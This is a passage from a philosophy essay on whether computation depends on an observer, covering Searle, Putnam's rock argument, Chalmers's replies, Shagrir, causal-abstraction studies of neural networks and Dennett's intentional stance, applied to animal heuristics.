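The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested a way to get rid of the little man by dividing his work among stupider ones. A computer might multiply 6 by 8 by repeatedly adding 6. To add, it converts the numbers to binary and applies a simple rule to the digits. At the bottom, its parts only switch between 0 and 1, which takes no intelligence. Searle replied that even the bottom level consists of 0s and 1s only for somebody who takes it that way, so one little man is still needed. This reply depends on the premise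 about symbols. If a state can count as a 0 or a 1 because of what it does in the circuit, no little man is needed to interpret it.

Searle also compared the visual system to a nail. Psychologists ask how the visual system computes an object's distance from the size of its image on the retina. He said one could similarly ask how a nail computes how far to travel into a board from the impact of the hammer and the density of the wood. Suppose the blow gives the nail 9 joules of energy and the wood resists with a steady force of 900 newtons. The depth is the energy divided by the force, which is 0.01 metres, or 1 centimetre. The formula may be useful to a carpenter, but supposing that the nail applies it would not help anyone understand hammering. Searle thought that supposing the visual system applies such a formula was just as unhelpful for understanding vision.

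The comparison fits some animals better than others. The wood stops the nail directly. The ant that measures a crack in a rock relies on how often it crosses its own scent trail, which can be a misleading guide to the crack's area. An experimenter who laid down extra trail could presumably make the ant treat a large crack as a small one. The nail has no comparable stand-in for the wood's density that could be wrong. This difference between ant and nail does not depend on how anyone describes them, though it does not prove that there are symbols in the ant.

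In a 1990 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith gave another reason to think that an inner state can function without anyone reading it. He had written that vision somehow translates an image into "there is a car approaching me on the wrong side of the road". Searle objected that the brain doesn't translate anything, because its chain of chemical events leads to a visual experience, not a string of words. Maynard Smith asked him to imagine a computer that drives a car. Its program must pick out the patterns on a screen that correspond to an oncoming car and slam on the brakes when it finds one. It can do this without producing any words or needing a little man to read them.

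Searle could answer that the engineers supply the interpretation. But the brakes respond to the pattern, not to the engineers' interpretation of it, and no engineers supply an interpretation for an animal that jumps out of the car's way.

### Whether a program causes anything

Searle also argued that if 0s and 1s exist only relative to an observer, a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware that runs it. The program would then not explain behaviour in the way cognitive scientists hope. They want it to explain behaviour much as a germ explains a disease, through what the germ does in the body.

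Searle saw that this looks wrong, because people often explain what a computer does by naming its program. For example, pressing a key has one result rather than another because the machine is running the text editor vi rather than Emacs. Searle compared this with explaining that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*. He thought both explanations rely on the author's intentions. Without an author, there is only a pattern of events, and we can conclude from the pattern only that something causes it. Similarly, a word processor simulates a typewriter, but we don't infer from this that typewriters work by running word processors.

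Maynard Smith agreed that similar performance does not show a shared procedure, citing a chess program that plays well but not in the way people do. The broader claim about causal powers adds less than it appears to because, as Endicott noticed, Searle denies that symbols have causal powers on the grounds that they depend on an observer. Anyone who rejects that premise can therefore reject this argument too.

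A thermostat also has no powers beyond those of its metal and wires, yet a broken thermostat can explain why a house is cold. A good explanation doesn't have to name an extra force. Searle could accept this about thermostats, since he held that something is a thermostat because it produces a certain physical effect. But then his opponents need only show that a mental procedure can also be defined by its effects.

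One of Searle's own examples suggests that it can. He thought a classic 1959 study of the frog's eye explained how the eye works without mentioning programs. One type of nerve fibre fires when a sharp edge moves into its part of the visual field and stops there, and it keeps firing regardless of the edge's shape or whether the object is larger or smaller than that part of the field. Searle remarked that nobody calls this the mere hardware of some program. That is true, but the description is itself fairly abstract, since it lists what makes a difference to the fibre and what does not, and leaves out the chemistry. A description of a heuristic has much the same form, because it specifies which information an animal uses and which it ignores.

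### Long division, and a dilemma for unconscious processes

Searle accepted that algorithms can explain behaviour. A person doing long division goes through the steps consciously. The rules lead logically from the problem to the answer, and her effort to follow them causes her to write down each digit. Nobody else has to interpret her marks, because she understands them herself. The same is true of heuristics that people apply consciously, so the argument should conclude only that no animal intrinsically uses a heuristic *unconsciously*.

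Searle argued that an unconscious brain process cannot run an algorithm. The mathematician Alan Turing had described a person and a machine running the same algorithm, the person consciously and the machine unconsciously. According to Searle, the machine does this only because people outside it interpret its states. He argued that an unconscious brain process cannot run an algorithm as the person does, because it is not conscious, or as the machine does, because nobody outside the brain is using it to compute. He concluded that such a process can at most resemble the running of a program, and that the resemblance explains nothing.

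Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, applied Searle's distinction between real and as-if representation to a spider. Suppose neurophysiologists find one state of its nervous system that seems to represent where a fly is in the web, another that seems to represent the best route to the fly, and a third that seems to represent the second-best route. Searle treated consciousness as something a creature either has or lacks, and said he had no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs or snails have it. If the spider is conscious, the scientists may be describing real representations. If it isn't, they are making an as-if ascription. Dennett asked how they could tell which they were doing.

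Searle could reply that some facts are hard to discover. But this would make biology depend on those facts in an odd way, because the scientists might know how each state arises, how it affects the spider's legs and what happens when they block it, and still have no idea whether the spider chooses its route by a rule.

### Defining computation by function

The dilemma would fail if there were a third way to run an algorithm, one that needs neither a conscious mind nor an outside interpreter. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, proposed one based on function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood and a refrigerator's is to keep food cold. On his account, a computing mechanism is one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings according to a general rule. The strings need not mean anything. For instance, a machine can sort items correctly or incorrectly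 whether or not they stand for something else. Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, likewise held that function rather than meaning determines which computational state a system is in.

An account of computation based on function allows for mistakes. If a mechanism is computing a function *f* and produces something other than *f(i)* for input *i*, it has miscomputed, just as a heart that fails to pump has malfunctioned. A hurricane or a planet cannot miscompute, and Piccinini thought a good account should classify such things as not computing. Searle had started from a very loose definition of computation, on which even a wall might run a word processor, and concluded that there is no fact about what the brain computes. Piccinini concluded instead that the definition was wrong, because computer scientists and neuroscientists use evidence to settle what a system computes.

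Searle answered that functions depend on observers too. In a passage that Dennett quotes, he wrote that "the heart does not have any functions" in addition to its causal relations. In his view, the heart causes blood to move, but saying that it is *for* moving blood expresses the importance we attach to survival. Dennett pointed out that, if so, an aeroplane's wings are for flying because engineers designed them to be, but an eagle's wings are not for anything. If one biologist said that they were adaptations for flight and another that they were racks for displaying feathers, neither would be closer to the truth.

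That consequence is hard to accept, and accepting it would not eliminate heuristics entirely. The ant's crossings of its trail would still causally affect which cracks the colony moves into, and only the claim that the ant had made a mistake would depend on us.

The gate that computes either "and" or "or" seems to be a problem for Piccinini, because its makers could use it either way. It is less of a problem for heuristics. Suppose a nerve cell fires only when two other cells both fire, and its firing makes the animal flee. If we label firing 1, the cell computes "and"; if we label it 0, the cell computes "or". The animal flees in the same circumstances under either label, so relabelling doesn't change the rule it follows.

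Piccinini's account also has critics who do not share Searle's conclusion. One reader of Piccinini's blog post *Does Computation Require Representation?* worried that the account would count simple enzymes and phototaxis (movement guided by light) as computing. That might be too generous for a theory of computation, but a theory of heuristics may have to include some phototaxis anyway, such as that of the copepod steering between two lamps. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects to the requirement that a computation be independent of the physical medium it runs in. Many philosophers also still accept Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. For them, Searle's question about symbols becomes a question about what makes an inner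 state represent something.

*Computation in Context* (2024) takes a position between Searle's and Piccinini's. It accepts that what a system computes is relative to a way of regarding it, but holds that once the context fixes that way, the claim that the system runs a given program is far from trivial. Similarly, a ship's speed relative to the water can differ from its speed relative to the shore, but each speed is a matter of fact.

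### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

The argument has returned in the debate about whether AI could be conscious. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, written at Google DeepMind, Lerchner (2026) holds that computation requires a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who turns continuous physical changes into a finite set of symbols. He concludes that no program could produce consciousness, because a conscious mapmaker has to exist before there can be a program. He allows that a machine might still be conscious, but because of its physical properties rather than the program it ran.

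Lerchner improves on Searle by separating a circuit's physical state from the symbol that state is taken to be. A circuit that settles at 5 volts is in a stable physical state whether or not anyone observes it, but he thinks only a mapmaker can treat that state as a member of an alphabet, such as 0 and 1. Against Piccinini, he imagines a device passing through a fixed series of voltages. The series could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, so he concludes that the mechanism alone doesn't determine what it computes.

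The example shows less than Lerchner claims. Piccinini can agree that the same string might stand for notes or prices, because his account ignores what strings stand for. The backwards melody is a better case, but a single series of states is poor evidence of a procedure. A device that produces 2, 4 and 6 might be doubling 1, 2 and 3 or repeatedly adding 2, and we can find out which by giving it other inputs, without relying on a mapmaker.

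Lerchner also says that his mapmaker is the whole organism, not a little man in the head. The organism's metabolism filters its continuous surroundings into discrete states. This is sensible, but it weakens the case against heuristics in animals, because an organism that can sort its surroundings for itself needs no outside interpreter. Lerchner requires the organism to have experiences, which makes the ant a doubtful case again. But he attributes the filtering to metabolism, which unconscious organisms also have.

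In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff reaches a conclusion like Searle's by a different argument. As he explains in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, computational models of the brain use mathematics that nothing physical can match. One example is the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a formula modellers use to find edges in an image. Taken literally, it requires a curve that never ends, exact derivatives and infinitely precise numbers. Kirchhoff argues that models of this kind therefore give us no evidence that nervous systems compute. He accepts that an ordinary computer can approximate the formula as closely as anyone likes, and denies that his view implies that computers don't compute. It is hard to see why an approximation should be good enough for a computer but not for a retina. Many heuristics also involve no such mathematics, such as a peahen's comparison of three or four males.

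### Rules without symbols

Even if Searle is right about computation, his conclusion applies to heuristics only if every heuristic is an algorithm in his sense. His own remark about thermostats gives a reason to doubt that every heuristic is. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. As the room warms, the strip bends back and opens the switch. The device contains no 0s or 1s to interpret.

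An animal could steer in a similar way. Suppose a predator chases its prey by keeping it at a constant angle θ₀, measured to the right of the predator's direction of travel. If the current angle is θ, the predator can do this by turning right at a rate of *k*(θ − θ₀), where *k* is a positive number that sets how sharply it responds. If the prey drifts too far to the right, θ exceeds θ₀ and the predator turns right until the two are equal. If the prey drifts too far to the left, the rate is negative and the predator turns left.

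Turning to keep the prey at a fixed angle is a heuristic by the ordinary definition, because it takes little effort and ignores the prey's distance, speed and future path. To use it, the animal needs a mechanism inside it that varies with the angle and makes the animal turn. Like a carburettor, this mechanism could be made of various materials, but only ones that produce the right effects. An experimenter could look for it by shifting the animal's view with a prism and seeing whether the animal turns to restore the angle. Whether the mechanism exists does not depend on anyone's interpretation, even if Searle is right that every computer ever built computes only relative to an observer.

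Other heuristics are more like the programs Searle had in mind. To compare males, the peahen needs an internal state that varies with the number of eyespots and lasts until she has seen the next male. This requirement is also about causes, but here it is more tempting to call the state a record of what she saw, and Searle would ask what makes it a record of anything.

If rules are defined by their effects, a thermostat follows one too. It relies on the temperature at one spot on a wall, ignores the rest of the house, and usually keeps the place comfortable. The predator and the thermostat both have a feedback loop, so anyone who thinks that only the predator uses a heuristic has to find another difference between them, and Searle would have pointed to the predator's hunger.

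## Whether a rock runs every program

A thermostat follows a rule if its inner states lead to one another in the way the rule requires. But a rock's inner states also lead to one another, and someone with enough freedom in labelling them might match them to the steps of any rule. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that this can be done. He was attacking functionalism, the view that having a mind means having the right functional organisation. If he was right, an ant runs the heuristic that biologists attribute to it, but so does the rock it nests in, and both run every other procedure as well.

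Searle made the same point informally when he said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* traces a 1970s version to Ian Hinckfuss, who suggested that a bucket of water in the sun could have a person's functional organisation if one sorted its states suitably. Putnam's version is the one to examine because he showed how to sort the states.

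### Putnam's construction

Putnam's proof is about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that fixes which state comes next. His example always alternates between two states, A and B, like a light that flashes on and off. If it starts in A and runs for seven steps, it goes through ABABABA.

To show that a rock implements this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07, Putnam proceeded as follows:

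1. Divide the period into seven intervals of one minute.
2. Consider the rock's total physical state at each moment, down to the last detail. Putnam argued that this state never repeats, because gravity and radiation from changing things elsewhere constantly affect the rock.
3. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection s₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇. No total state belongs to two collections, because none occurs twice.
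4. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
5. Let *a* stand for A and *b* for B.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's states | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Group | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

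The rock now goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any rock and any automaton. For example, grouping s₁ with s₄ and s₇, s₂ with s₅, and s₃ with s₆ gives ABCABCA.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, chose not to rely on the objection that *a* is a collection of unrelated states rather than a real state of the rock. He doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Computers also group states loosely. A wire that carries a 1 can be in an enormous number of total physical states, united mainly by how the rest of the circuit responds to them.

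### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objected instead that Putnam had described only what the rock happened to do. To implement an automaton that goes from state A to state B, a system must be such that if it were in a state corresponding to A, it would go into one corresponding to B, however it got there. He compared this requirement with the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

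The rock fails this requirement even for the steps it takes. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have been slightly cooler, and it might have entered a total state that belongs to none of the seven collections. Putnam argued that the rock's state determines what follows, since an all-knowing mathematician could work out the rest from that state and the influences on the rock. But those influences include ones that arrive during the later minutes. Chalmers thought it illegitimate to rely on these, because the earlier state is supposed to bring about the later one without them.

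The rock also fails to implement transitions that don't occur during the run. Suppose the automaton's table includes a state C that is followed by D, but a run starting in A never reaches C. Putnam's construction then assigns no state of the rock to C, so it cannot guarantee that D would follow. It reproduces only what Chalmers calls a trace, the sequence of states on a single run.

This matters for heuristics because a rule of thumb covers more than one case. On any one visit to a crack, the ant crosses its old trail either often or rarely, so a single visit fits many rules.

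### A clock and a dial

After refuting Putnam's proof, Chalmers repaired it. He imagined a system that contains a clock and a dial. The clock passes reliably through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The dial can be in any of many states and stays in whichever one it is set to. Neither is hard to find. Radioactive decay might supply a clock, and a mark on a rock can serve as a dial.

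Take an automaton in which A leads to B, B leads to A, C leads to D, and D leads to A. The table shows how to label the combined states of the clock and the dial.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

The dial is at 1, so the system goes through ABAB. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock was at 1, the system would have been in C and would have moved to D as the clock advanced. Every entry leads to the one on its right, which is the state that the automaton's table requires next. The last column needs a successor too, so Chalmers assumed a clock that never runs out of new states. The labelling now satisfies all the requirements about what would have happened otherwise, including those about states that the system never visits.

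The method works for every automaton that receives no input. The starting state of such an automaton determines all its later states, so a row of the table can list them in order. If some states have not yet appeared, another dial position supplies another row.

This result did not trouble Chalmers, who concluded that automata without input have too little structure to describe a mind, since a clock and a dial are enough to implement them. He wrote that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a cognitive system because it could not have gone through a different sequence.

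### Adding inputs

Turing described a simple machine that takes input. A wheel with three positions turns by a third of a turn each second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights up when the wheel stops in one particular position. The wheel's next position depends on both its current position and the brake. A clock cannot replace the wheel, because it would move to its next state whether the brake was on or off.

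Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement machines like this, because we cannot label inputs and outputs as freely as inner states. He made the more limited claim that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. This claim is more damaging for the question of heuristics, because it would mean that whenever two rules fit an animal's behaviour equally well, the animal is running both. Quine's distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by it would then disappear.

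Chalmers gave an example of two such automata. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, but outputs 0 at each step of the test and again at the end, whatever the result. Nobody could tell them apart by their outputs, but the first surely need not implement the second.

Putnam's construction does not show that it does, because it again covers only the inputs that happened to arrive. But Chalmers found that the claim would hold with one more part, an input memory, which enters a different state for every possible series of inputs, for example by keeping a list of them. The list fixes which state the prime-tester would be in, so that state can label the list. Suppose the prime-tester tries one divisor per step, starting with 2. A list showing that 91 arrived six steps ago then gets the label "dividing 91 by 7". With a dial and such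 a list, the device that only outputs 0 implements the prime-tester, even though no part of it does any division.

Chalmers called this result "quite counterintuitive". He thought the problem came from treating each state of an automaton as a single unit with no internal structure.

### States with separate parts

David Chalmers's solution was the combinatorial-state automaton, whose states have several parts. Its table specifies how each part changes, given the other parts and the input. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and every combination of the parts must lead to the right next combination.

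A peahen might choose the male with the most eyespots by keeping track of two numbers, the highest count so far and the count for the male in front of her. If these are 150 and 140, she keeps to her earlier choice. If she really works like this, something in her stores the 150 separately, and changing only that stored count to 130 should make her switch to the male in front of her. Whether she works this way is a fact about her nervous system, though her ordinary behaviour does not reveal it.

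The rock fails because nothing ensures that its regions would respond correctly if some of their states were changed. An automaton with only ten parts, each with two possible values, has 1,024 possible combinations. Someone could pick out ten regions of the rock and label what they did between 12:00 and 12:07. But if one region had been in its 12:02 state while the others were in their 12:05 states, there is no reason to expect that the rock would have continued as specified in the automaton's table.

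Adding an input memory to each region does not help, because a region that records only its own past cannot respond to the other regions, as the table usually requires. For the memory to help, each region would have to record the state of every region. With three regions, every record would then triple in length at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, so the system would soon be larger than the known universe.

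Chalmers wanted his account to exclude these impossibly large systems in principle, perhaps by requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, but he did not work out how. He also worried that the demand for separate regions was too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value from place to place, so no fixed region corresponds to the value, yet the computer still stores it.

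Even so, the account restores the difference between a rule that fits and a rule that guides. A full description of the prime-tester includes one part for the number and another for the current divisor, while a device that only keeps a list has no part that works as the divisor. The account's test resembles the one Evans and Davies proposed for tacit knowledge, since both check for separate causes behind separate parts of a rule. It also refutes Searle's wall example, but not his deeper claim that symbols need an interpreter, which he could make equally well about a real computer.

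### Whether unused possibilities can matter

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied that Chalmers was giving weight to things that never happen. He imagined a robot whose program supposedly gives it conscious experiences. For a while, the robot looks at a red square and reports its colour. Because its input is fixed, it takes only one branch wherever its program could go two ways. If someone deletes the unused branches one at a time, nothing that actually happens in the robot changes. But by the end it can go through only one sequence of states, and Putnam's method can find that sequence in any rock.

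If the original robot experiences red and the stripped-down one experiences nothing, then the experience must have faded because someone deleted instructions that the robot was not using. Bishop thought this absurd. He concluded that if running a program is enough for experience, rocks have experiences too, and tiny minds are everywhere. These minds are the "pixies" in his *Dancing with Pixies*. He took this conclusion as a reason to reject the idea that running a program is enough.

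Chalmers objected that the stripped-down robot is only a clockwork toy. Bishop answered with a robot that has a complete program but a damaged camera, which always delivers an image of a red square. Like the stripped-down robot, it gives the same report whatever is in front of it, but its program runs as before and its experience would presumably be unchanged. In a short reply on his website, Chalmers compared the robot with the damaged camera to a blind person. A blind person has lost some input, but their inner processes would still respond differently if other inner states were different. The stripped-down robot has lost that sensitivity. Chalmers thought it plausible that a blind person is conscious but that a humanlike system preprogrammed to go through one series of brain states is not.

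He admitted that it may be hard to see how an unused capacity could affect experience, but added that it is hard to see how any physical property could. That answer will satisfy only people who already accept that physical properties give rise to experience in some way we do not understand. Bishop's argument still gives some reason to doubt that consciousness consists in running a program.

This argument has much less force against heuristics. Suppose someone disabled whatever makes an ant reject small cracks, and the ant then visited a large one. The visit might go exactly as it would have before, but the ant would no longer have a rule for telling large cracks from small ones. Having a rule depends partly on what one would do in other cases, whether or not having an experience does. When a colleague, Peter Fletcher, objected that going through a certain series of states is not enough for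 recognising a string of symbols, Bishop left open whether recognition requires the right responses to other strings, and denied only that experience does.

### One device that runs two programs

Shagrir accepts that a rock does not implement a complex automaton with many parts, but he argues that a system can meet all of Chalmers's conditions for two different automata at once. His example is an electronic gate with three levels of output. It gives more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. The gate computes "and" if voltages above 5 count as 1, and "or" if voltages above 2.5 count as 1. Changing an ordinary gate from "and" to "or" requires swapping 0 and 1, but here one only has to move the threshold between them.

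| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 1 means above 5 | If 1 means above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 5 | Above 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| One above 5, one below 2.5 | 2.5 to 5 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Both 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Both below 2.5 | Below 2.5 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The gate computes "and" if the line is drawn at 5 volts and "or" if it is drawn at 2.5 volts. Both descriptions are true of what the gate would do with any input, and neither relies on an odd collection of states like those in Putnam's rock. Shagrir also describes a gate that computes "and" wherever one draws the line. An engineer could alternate the two kinds of gate to build a chain that performs four "and" operations on one reading and "and", "or", "and", "or" on the other. The same technique works for circuits of any size.

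Shagrir directed this against the idea that performing the right computation is enough to have a mind. If it were, one could build a single system with two minds, neither aware of the other. Chalmers had already accepted that possibility, noting that one computer can run two programs at once. He also accepted that an observer may choose among several computational descriptions, but held that the accuracy of each is an objective matter.

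Shagrir argues that the effects of the gate's output may not settle which program it runs. If any output above 2.5 volts moves a robot's arm, "or" seems the natural description. But he points out that the arm might also have three levels (staying still, moving a little or moving a lot), and then the same choice comes up again. According to *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, he thinks the choice sometimes depends on what the system's states represent.

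For an animal, having two correct descriptions may be harmless. Suppose an animal stays put if neither its eyes nor its ears detect danger, walks away if one of them does, and runs if both do. It follows both the rule "Leave if either sense detects danger" and the rule "Run if both do". These rules are compatible, and a full description with three levels includes them both. Shagrir agrees that his gate has such a description, from which the "and" and the "or" both follow. A biologist who wants to know what the animal does can give the full description without deciding which of the simpler ones is the real program.

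### Matching any algorithm to a neural network

Putnam's problem has come up again in research on artificial neural networks. The theory behind experiments that change a network's inner activity, like those on addition, is called causal abstraction. It requires a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, given these assumptions:

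- One could in principle list the possible inputs, as with sentences or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are suitably ordered, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
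- The network gives the right answers.

The result is close to Putnam's claim that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. It assumes that layers never lose information, which gives the network something like Chalmers's input memory. A sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the network's activity and then assign whatever value the algorithm would have at that point.

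Chalmers had blocked this trick by tying each part of an automaton to its own physical region. Researchers reasonably relaxed that requirement because networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons. But Chalmers had warned that if an arbitrary map of the whole system can define the parts, requiring them to be separate rules nothing out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm, even under the stricter causal conditions that philosophers had presumed would defeat arguments like Putnam's.

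Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps could be found in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in an inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. If a network uses this algorithm, replacing that variable with its value from a sentence in which the giver was named first should change the answer to "Kristi".

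The researchers trained maps for several small language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million adjustable parameters. Only the two larger models had learned the task. But with a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size even before training, when their parameters were random. These untrained networks could not do the task at all, so the map must have supplied the ability they lacked. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that gives the right answers.

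A smaller network gave a similar result. Its task was to say whether two pairs of items were either both matched or both unmatched. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the pattern of activity, an algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third. With flexible maps it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer appeared to show where in the network the pairs are checked. One rival algorithm, which copies the first item and leaves the rest for later, stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Training may fail to find a map even when one has been proved to exist, and the researchers attributed this result to maps that were still not powerful enough.

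This problem affects the studies of addition in language models less where they copied activity unchanged from one run to another. Those experiments used no flexible map between the two runs, so the answer 14 could not have come from such a map.

### Limits on the map

Sutter and colleagues discuss three ways to restrict the maps. The first is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map matched the algorithm well only after the model had learned the task, which is roughly what one would hope for. But other research has found that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify the intuition in favour of linear maps. The second is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, though nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity.

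The third is to test the map on new cases, and this seems the most promising. A flexible map trained on sentences with one set of names did poorly on sentences with other names, because it had largely memorised its examples. However, the flexible maps did generalise to new examples that were more like the old ones, so passing a test does not prove that a map is good.

Testing on new cases also shows what is wrong with the claim that a rock runs every program. Douglas Hofstadter complained in 1981 that one can construct mappings of this kind only after the program has run. Bishop replied that engineers also have to stipulate that 5 volts means "true", and that anyone who knows the sequence of states can read it off a rock. But engineers state their rule about voltages once, and can then use the circuit to get answers they do not already have. To label the rock's state in the next minute, someone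 must first work out the automaton's next state by other means, so the rock does not help them find it.

In a related argument about psychology, Egan (2012) says that deviant implementations like Putnam's do not make computational explanations trivial once we consider how a creature uses the computation to exercise an ability. The ant uses its trail crossings to judge a crack. Biologists can use this to predict what it will do in a crack that no ant has visited, but nobody can use a mapping made up for the rock to predict what the rock will do in new conditions.

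More than one description may still fit. One biologist might say that the ant counts its crossings, and another that it adds up the scent it meets. They could try to settle this by strengthening the old trail without changing its path, which should increase the total scent but not the number of crossings. If no change to the ant or its surroundings could ever distinguish the two descriptions, the biologists probably have nothing left to disagree about.

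## Treating a system as an agent, and whether the agency is really there

Someone setting a trap for a fox thinks about what the fox wants and what it is likely to notice, not about its nerves. Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this habit. He held that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as an agent predicts its behaviour well enough. His theory therefore has to explain why a fox passes this test and a rock does not.

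In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, one works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, one assumes that the thing has a certain design and will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, one has to go back to the physics.

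To take the *intentional stance* toward a system is to treat it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do what best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett's main rule for beliefs is to attribute to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as that somebody lied to it.

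The intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and to some extent on clams, apple trees and even lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Searle would call that an as-if ascription, as distinct from a real one. Dennett thought any attempt to separate real believers from things we merely treat as believers would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary decision. He proposed instead that a system is a believer, in the fullest sense, if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively.

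### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett himself raised the problem that the lectern in his lecture room could count as a rational agent, one that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern stays put, as such an agent would, but if that is enough to make it a believer, then everything is a believer.

Dennett answered that we learn nothing from this prediction, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. With people, animals and chess computers, we can use the stance to learn things we have no other practical way of finding out. A chess player usually cannot foresee an opponent's exact move, but she can tell that only about half a dozen of the legal moves are worth considering.

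This answer seems to make belief depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting anything, and a clever enough physicist wouldn't need to think of people that way. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling, so we might be no more than thermostats to them.

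Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. The Martians could discover this by repeating their calculations for those movements, which supports Dennett's claim that it is a fact about the world and not about our limited abilities.

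He also described a prediction contest in which a Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She learns that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision. The Earthling's success would look like magic to anyone who did not know about the intentional stance. Although we choose whether to adopt the stance, its success does not depend on our choice.

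### What a thermostat could believe

At most, a thermostat believes that something or other is too high or too low. Dennett pointed out that it is too generous to grant it even about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, because it has no concept of heat or of boilers. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

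Suppose engineers improve the thermostat. They give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that a house in Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer jobs the device could do without a redesign. Eventually the only one left is heating a building, and Dennett thought its inner states would then be about heat. He saw no single moment at which this happens. He thought a thermostat and a person differ in degree, though enormously.

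### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained more precisely what he thought the Martians were missing. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of 90 dots. The basic pattern alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, making five black bars, and his program added random error in amounts that varied between frames.

Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can instead describe the bars briefly and list the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, so the list takes 90 bits and the whole message is much shorter than 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a simple list of exceptions would take 2,250 bits, more than sending every dot, but an ideal code would need only about 730.

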